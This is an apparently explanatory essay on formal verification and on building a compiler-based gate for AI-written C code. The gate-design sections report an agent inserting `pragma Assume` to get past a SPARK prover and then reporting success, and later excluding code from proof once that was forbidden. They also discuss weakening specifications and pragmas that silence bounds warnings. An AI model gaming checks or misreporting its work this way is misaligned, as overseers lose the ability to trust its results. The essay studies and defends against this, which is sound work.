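
A program verifier checks code against a specification, which is a precise statement of what the code must do. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. Both turn the code and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver.

Dafny and Verus would both reject the `table[i]` example unless the writer had first dealt with numbers that are too large. An accepted program can't stop at that line, because the verifier has proved that the index is always in range. Verus also requires a proof that `price * quantity` fits in its type. In Dafny, an ordinary integer has no upper limit, so the product doesn't wrap around.

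The solver often needs help. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that writers in Dafny still have to add assertions, loop invariants and clauses showing that loops end, and it describes a tool that has a language model suggest them. In Lean, the writer can state almost any theorem but usually has to supply more of the proof. In CompCert, the verified C compiler, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

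All of these tools have a counterpart to the assumed cast. Dafny's verifier accepts any claim the writer makes about code that follows `assume false;`, because it treats that code as unreachable. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, although Lean prints a warning. The tools' checkers can also have soundness bugs, as Lean's did in 2026.

### The specification problem

A bounds checker needs no description of what a program is for. Staying inside the available memory is a requirement for every program, and the designers of the language defined it once. A verifier can establish much more, but somebody has to write down what "correct" means for each function. This Dafny method has a reasonable-looking specification for sorting an array:

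```dafny
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
{
  for k := 0 to a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] == 0
  {
    a[k] := 0;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line requires each element to be no larger than any later one. The method meets this requirement by replacing every element with zero. The proof is that after `k` steps the first `k` elements are zero, so at the end they all are, and 0 ≤ 0. The verifier and the proof are correct, but the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

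Repairing it takes some care. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 1:

| What the specification requires | A wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in order, and every number in it occurs in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| It is in order, and input and output contain the same distinct numbers | 1, 3, 3 |
| It is in order, and every number occurs as often as in the input | None |

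In Dafny, the last version needs one more line:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
```

A multiset records how often each element occurs, and `old` refers to the array before the call. Even this specification doesn't limit how long the method may take. If the array held customer records sorted by name and the program re-sorted them by city, the specification would also have to state whether customers in the same city should stay in name order, which only the person who wants the program knows.

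*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), from the verification company Runtime Verification, describes a second gap. When a model translates a program into a verifier's language and proves something about the translation, the proof may not apply to the original program. The paper cites a test in which Claude had to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a method for getting several computers to agree on a shared record. Claude essentially reproduced the description from the original Raft paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. The leading models' descriptions in that test scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

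Models also go wrong when they turn a requirement into formal language. In one of the examples that Tolmach and Klaus discuss, researchers gave a model a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The model's version in Lean declared `x` to be a natural number:

```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

No natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean will accept a proof of the false claim even if Lean has no bugs. In another cited study, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Model-written specifications for Verus had similar faults, and language models acting as judges missed a quarter of them.

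If a model can edit both the specification and the code, weakening the specification may be the quickest way to a successful proof.

For some tasks, the existing program can serve as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating definitions and proofs from the proof assistant Rocq (formerly called Coq) into Lean. The tool generates a theorem from the source that any valid translation must satisfy, so the model doing the translation can't change what counts as correct. Converting C to Checked C is a similar task, since the converted program should behave like the original whenever the original stays within bounds. The Checked C compiler doesn't check this, so a model that changed what a function computes while adding its annotations would get no error.

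### Programs that models have verified

Language models have made proofs much easier to write. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this would bring formal verification into ordinary software development, using the same reasoning as Mohammed and colleagues did about annotations. Kleppmann expected the difficulty to move to the specification.

This kind of checking can go a long way when the specification is easy, as in this example from mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a complete Lean proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Its final theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A reader can compare that one line with what Fermat wrote and rely on Lean to check the proof.

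Few programs have such a short and settled specification. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem got around this by using tests that already existed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small function that passes its input to the library:

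```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

Fuzzing can only try a sample of the inputs, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. For 239 fuzz-test entry points, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under that size, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. They total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

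The work took a few weeks. By comparison, experts took about 20 person-years to verify the seL4 operating system kernel, which Tolmach and Klaus put at about 8,700 lines of C. But the seL4 proof establishes more, because it shows that the kernel does everything its specification requires.

These proofs go beyond Checked C's guarantee. They rule out halting on a failed run-time test, because a program that halts that way has not exited normally. They are also about the compiled program, as Necula and Lee's proofs were, so the C compiler doesn't have to be trusted. The trusted base still includes Rocq's kernel, the description of the processor and the operating system, and the statement of each property.

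The limits are substantial:

- A proof covers one entry point. A program that calls the library's functions in another order, or calls functions that the test never uses, gets no guarantee.
- Each program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. Most people use these libraries on other processors.
- Claude found bugs in some libraries and patched them before completing the proof, so that proof doesn't cover an unpatched copy.
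- Claude did not manage to prove every target it tried.
- Exiting normally is a weak requirement. A library function that "sorted" every array into zeros would meet it.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to remove the limit on processors. In September 2026, two security companies, Zellic and V12, started building a Lean model of programs running on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. They combined language models with expert guidance. By the end of October, they had a proof covering a complete Linux program, including glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems.

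glibc accounts for much of the difficulty. It typically executes about ten times as many different instructions before a program's `main` function starts as musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used on RISC-V. Its version of `strcmp` for the processor in question has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, whereas musl's has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The proof had to deal with all of this before it reached any code that a programmer had written.

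The resulting theorem still assumes one particular processor model, an operating system where memory requests never fail, and no interference from outside the program. It also allows the program to crash while glibc starts up, as long as the program does nothing forbidden first. Once a run reaches `main`, it must end in the way the theorem specifies. The program has a single thread, as in Anthropic and Theorem's work, so neither project covers data races.

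## How would such a checker be set up as the gate for model-written C?

A gate is an automatic check that every proposed change to a program must pass before it is accepted. Careful software teams already use gates. *Fill Out All The Margins* (Nyman, Wheeler and Poyarekar, 2026) describes holding back a change until someone has fixed every problem the analysis tools report or ruled it out as a false alarm. When a language model writes the change, someone other than the model has to decide which reports are false alarms.

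Nobody seems to have used Checked C as a gate for model-written code, so the design below is untested as a whole. Most of it would also apply to `-fbounds-safety`. The table lists the steps in order and the basis for each.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Accept changes only to permitted files, and build them with a fixed compiler and flags | Reasoning, and common practice in projects on verified code |
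| 2. Refuse undecided bounds | Evidence: the compiler's documented behaviour |
| 3. Require every new file to be a checked region | The blame theorem |
| 4. Refuse unchecked blocks and assumed casts, or send them to a person | Evidence: an agent used similar statements to get past a prover |
| 5. Have people write and lock the interfaces to ordinary C | Reasoning from the language's rules, with some evidence from other verifiers |
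| 6. Isolate the ordinary C where possible | A proof and a small experiment with one sandbox |
| 7. Run tests | Evidence: tests found faults in code that had passed a prover |
| 8. Limit the number of attempts | Reasoning, with some evidence from other languages |

### Settings that the model can't change

The Checked C manual lists one option that silences the warnings about undecided bounds and another that turns off the whole extension. A model that can edit the build instructions can add either. The gate should therefore run where the model has no write access, with its own copies of the compiler, build instructions, interfaces and tests. The model submits only changes to certain files. The grader in *Vero* (2026), a test of whether agents can build verified software, similarly restores everything outside the places where the agent may write, so it doesn't have to recognise each kind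 of tampering.

The gate could compile a new file called `parse.c` with this command:

```
clang -Wall -Werror -c parse.c
```

With `-Werror`, the compiler rejects code that contains a comparison it cannot decide, as the blame theorem requires. `-Wall` adds Clang's common warnings, including the one for `_Ptr<char> p = p`, a self-initialization that Checked C's own rules allow.

The team should keep using one compiler version because each version has its own soundness bugs. The team can add rules for known bugs, such as rejecting any static pointer whose bounds depend on a parameter.

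Fixed flags are not enough, because Clang also takes instructions about warnings from the source code:

```c
#pragma clang diagnostic ignored "-Wcheck-bounds-decls"
```

A pragma in the source can silence the bounds warnings for the code below it. The gate should refuse every pragma except the one that opens a checked region. A short list of permitted pragmas is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because someone would have to keep the forbidden list complete.

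The gate should also reject code that crashes the compiler. *Assertion failure during LLVM IR generation for dynamic bounds cast* (john-h-kastner, 2021) reports a crash on one kind of dynamic cast. A script that only searches the compiler's output for the word "error" might miss such a crash and use a file left over from an earlier build.

### Code that needs a person

The line `#pragma CHECKED_SCOPE ON` makes a file a checked region. In the manual's example, it comes after the included headers, so it doesn't cover them. The gate must also require the line in any header the model adds. A person should review changes to existing files of ordinary C, because the compiler guarantees nothing about such code.

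Inside a checked region, a writer can still open an unchecked block and put an assumed cast in it. The best evidence for refusing both comes from *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), which describes AI agents writing security software in SPARK, a subset of Ada with an automatic prover. When the agent failed to prove some conditions while working on the encryption scheme ML-KEM, it inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes the prover accept a statement without proof. It then reported success, but a human reviewer noticed the assumption.

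Philipp then changed the agent's instructions to forbid this use of `pragma Assume`. The agent stopped doing it but began excluding code from the proof in many places. Philipp could not ban exclusion automatically because some code, such as network connection handling, needs it. The rule therefore still depends on written instructions and human review.

A team can avoid that difficulty by putting the exceptions in separate files. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a safe mode that forbids unsafe language features in an agent's code but lets the agent use library modules that someone has verified and marked as safe. In Checked C, a person could write a small logging function that contains the unchecked call to `printf`. The model's code would call that function and need no unchecked block of its own.

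The gate has to find unchecked blocks even when they are inside a macro, a name that stands for a piece of code. A text search for `_Unchecked` could miss such a block, so the gate should inspect the program after the compiler has expanded the macros. *TLA-Verus* (2026), which has agents write proofs for the Rust verifier Verus, similarly checks for assumptions hidden in macros. The gate should also refuse assembly code, since the compiler doesn't check what that code does to memory.

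### Interfaces and isolation

Whoever writes the interface to an ordinary function becomes part of the trusted base, so a person should read the function and write its interface, and the gate should use only a locked copy of that interface. The gate must also stop the model from redeclaring the function in its own file with different bounds. A simple way to do this is to let the model declare only functions whose bodies it also supplies.

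Projects that use other verifiers protect their specifications in much the same way. According to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), most systems for generating verified code filter out unproved assumptions and modified specifications. The training system in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) extracts the specification from each submitted program and compares it with the original, which catches any clause the model added, dropped or changed.

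A locked interface can still be wrong. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) examined a sample of programs that had passed Dafny, Verus or Lean, and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Bounds are simpler than those specifications, so the error rate for interfaces may well be lower, but nobody has measured it.

Where possible, the team should also move the ordinary C into a sandbox such as CheckedCBox, or into a separate process, since the operating system keeps the memory of different processes apart. Either way, the team has to do this before the model starts writing code, and copying data across the boundary takes time.

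### Tests from outside

A program that passes the compiler can still stop at run time or compute the wrong thing. A mistake by one of Philipp's agents shows why the tests should not all come from the writer. In FrodoKEM, another encryption scheme, the agent wrote a function that always encoded two bits per number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The prover accepted the function, and the error was exposed only by testing it against published values for the larger versions.

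The other mistake was in code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The agent swapped two inputs when it calculated the encryption keys. The code passed the prover and completed the opening exchange of messages, but failed on the first encrypted packet it exchanged with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If the agent had written both ends of the test, both could have contained the same swap, and the test could have passed.

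When a model converts existing code, the gate can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Asking a model whether the two versions are equivalent is less reliable. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) tested this on 20 problems, seven of them involving changes made for `-fbounds-safety`. The model hallucinated on eight of the 20, and a separate verifier caught six of those.

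### A worked example: reading a name from a message

Suppose a server receives messages that contain a name. The first byte gives the length of the name, and the name follows. People have written and locked these declarations:

```c
int read_name(_Array_ptr<unsigned char> msg : count(len), int len);
int store(_Array_ptr<unsigned char> s : count(n), int n);
```

`store` already exists and copies `n` characters into the user's record. The model has to write `read_name`, which should return -1 for a malformed message. This is its first attempt:

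```c
int read_name(_Array_ptr<unsigned char> msg : count(len), int len) {
    if (len < 1) return -1;
    int n = msg[0];
    _Array_ptr<unsigned char> name : count(n) = msg + 1;
    return store(name, n);
}
```

The declaration of `name` requires the memory from `msg + 1` to `msg + 1 + n`. The compiler can establish only that `msg` extends to `msg + len`, and nothing in the code relates `n` to `len`. It can't determine whether the required range fits within those bounds, so the gate rejects the file.

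The checker is right to refuse the program. If a five-byte message starts with a length byte of 200, only four bytes remain for a 200-byte name. With the default settings, the program would compile and `store` would copy 196 bytes from past the end of the message into the user's record.

The model reads the error and replaces the declaration of `name`:

```c
    _Array_ptr<unsigned char> name : count(n) = 0;
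    _Unchecked {
        name = _Assume_bounds_cast<_Array_ptr<unsigned char>>(
            msg + 1, count(n));
    }
```

The error goes away, but the program still copies the same 196 bytes. The gate finds the unchecked block and refuses the file again, this time with a message that recommends a dynamic cast. The model's third attempt also adds the missing comparison:

```c
    if (n > len - 1) return -1;
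    _Array_ptr<unsigned char> name : count(n) =
        _Dynamic_bounds_cast<_Array_ptr<unsigned char>>(
            msg + 1, count(n));
```

The cast checks that `msg + 1 + n` is at most `msg + len`, which the new `if` line guarantees. Without that line, a malformed message would make the program stop at the cast, so anyone could take the server down with one message. The compiler accepts the code with or without the `if` line, so the gate needs a test that sends a malformed message.

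| Version | Compiler, default settings | Gate | Five-byte message that starts with 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Warning | Refuses | Copies 196 bytes from outside the message |
| Assumed cast | No message | Refuses | Copies the same 196 bytes |
| Dynamic cast only | No message | Refuses after a failed test | Stops the program |
| Dynamic cast and length comparison | No message | Accepts | Returns -1 |

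A reviewer doesn't need to follow the pointer arithmetic in the accepted version, but still has to read the code that calls it. Suppose ordinary C code receives each message into a 1,024-byte buffer and calls `read_name(buf, 1024)` when only five bytes have arrived. All 200 characters of the supposed name are inside the buffer, so every check passes, but 196 of them are left over from earlier messages and may belong to another user. The compiler would accept this call even in checked code, because the buffer does have 1,024 bytes.

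The reviewer must also confirm that callers handle a result of -1 and that the length byte counts only the name, not itself. If `store` is ordinary C, the reviewer must read its interface too.

### Errors after writing or types during writing

In this example, the model received compiler errors after it finished each attempt. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) measured how much such feedback helps with Rust. They gave seven recent models two kinds of task: translating C libraries into Rust and using recently changed Rust libraries. On average, 65.9% of the programs failed to compile without feedback, and 20.7% failed with up to 15 or 20 rounds of it, depending on the task.

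Feedback tends to help most in the first few rounds, as *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026) found when it gave models five rounds of feedback in ABAP, a language for business software. A limit of about five attempts would therefore sacrifice little of the benefit, and it reduces the risk that a model hits a soundness bug through repeated attempts. When Byrnes and Dodds' tool fails to annotate a function, it leaves a comment recording the failure. A gate should report failures too, because the function may have no valid annotation until a person changes the design.

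In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) found that models given feedback corrected syntax and run-time errors far more readily than logic errors.

The alternative is to prevent type errors while the model writes. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from a list of candidates with assigned probabilities. In constrained decoding, another program checks whether the code could still become a valid program with each proposed token added. If not, it sets that token's probability to zero and the model's software draws another.

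In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) did this for part of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. In one example, the model had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs text. Without the constraint, the model would have continued with `, 10)`, which is a type error. The constraint ruled that out, so the model wrote `.toString()` instead, which turns the number into text.

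On two sets of programming tasks, the method reduced compiler errors by 75.3% and 52.1%. When the models wrote new code, the share of programs that worked rose by only 3.5% in relative terms. Generation took 39% to 52% longer.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same constraint on the same six models and found that it usually made the programs worse. On one set of tasks, Qwen2.5 32B got 82.3% right without the constraint and 72.3% with it. The constraint covers only part of TypeScript, so it forbids some valid code. It would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model wrote without it.

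One of those programs called a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the constraint does not. After writing `is`, the constrained model completed the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that does something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

The two studies probably disagree because they applied the constraint differently. Mündler and colleagues kept any program that compiled without it and used it only to replace programs that didn't, whereas Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program. In a separate experiment, Biagiola and colleagues found that the constraint helped with a simple configuration format, where it could cover the whole language.

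Generative compilation, the method that Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues propose, falls between feedback and constrained decoding. While the model is still writing, a tool completes the unfinished program with harmless placeholders and sends it to the real Rust compiler. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the message and starts again from that point or from the beginning. This reduced the average share of programs that failed to compile from 20.7% to 13.1%. It also reported errors a median of 3 lines after their source, compared with 89 when the compiler ran at the end.

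For Checked C, ordinary feedback is the practical choice. Constrained decoding needs the model's token probabilities, which the companies behind the strongest models generally don't provide. Someone would also have to write a program that predicts from half a function whether the compiler can prove the bounds in the rest, and any approximation would probably forbid good code. A tool that completes unfinished programs would be easier to build, since the one for Rust has about 5,000 lines while the Rust compiler's front end has about 600,000. These methods only help the writer, so a bug in them can't make unsafe code pass if the gate still compiles the finished file.

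### Experience with agents behind a prover

Philipp's project is the closest published example of such a gate in use. The agents wrote about 76,000 lines of SPARK code, and the prover showed that it has no overflows, out-of-bounds accesses or uninitialised reads. The proof also rules out failed run-time checks, which Checked C's guarantee allows. Philipp gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

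For FrodoKEM, this supervision took about six hours, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. Philipp puts the saving at 20 to 40 times but describes the single comparison as illustrative. The project started with GPT-5.5 and later switched to Claude Opus 4.8, with no observable change in quality. This is some evidence that the checker's strictness matters more than the choice among capable models.

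Agents don't always try to get around a checker. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), agents built a compiler with machine-checked proofs and repaired faults that tests exposed in it. The researchers found no sign of cheating in the compiler or the repairs. But a team can't tell in advance whether an agent will cheat, so the checks for unproved assumptions are still worth running, and they take little effort.

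### The price of strict rules

A strict gate refuses some correct code. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (October 2026) describes a case in which a model wrote a safe matrix multiplication program, but the checker couldn't confirm that the program's reads stayed in bounds. After seeing the error, the model stated the buffer sizes and left the calculation unchanged. Such repairs were common in the study.

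Other repairs change the program, such as the length parameters that Mohammed and colleagues' tool adds. Under the gate's rules, a person would then have to review any callers in ordinary C. The model can still write most of the code, but these repairs give people more to review.

Run-time checks make programs slower, though the slowdown can be small. *Eliminate bounds safety vulnerabilities in C and C++* (Na and Dionne, 2026) reports that Apple tested `-fbounds-safety` in its kernel's networking code. In 93% of the tests the slowdown was too small to distinguish from noise, and in the rest it was under 2%.

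Stopping in production is a more serious problem. A web server can restart after a failed check, but a program that controls a machine may have no safe way to stop. Its developers would have to handle the failure in code or use a verifier to prove the check can't fail.

All of this creates pressure to loosen the rules. The Checked C manual gives options to silence the warnings for programmers who don't want to change their code "until the static checking gets smarter." If the gate rejects a correct program when a deadline is near, the team will be tempted to silence the warnings, which will then be off for the next program too.

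Approving a single exception is safer than changing the settings. Na and Dionne recommend that developers audit unsafe conversions and remove them over time. A gate could support this by recording who approved each exception and why, and by requiring a new review whenever the surrounding code changes. The number of exceptions also matters, because a reviewer can work out whether the bounds are right for one assumed cast a week, but will probably start approving them unread at fifty a day.
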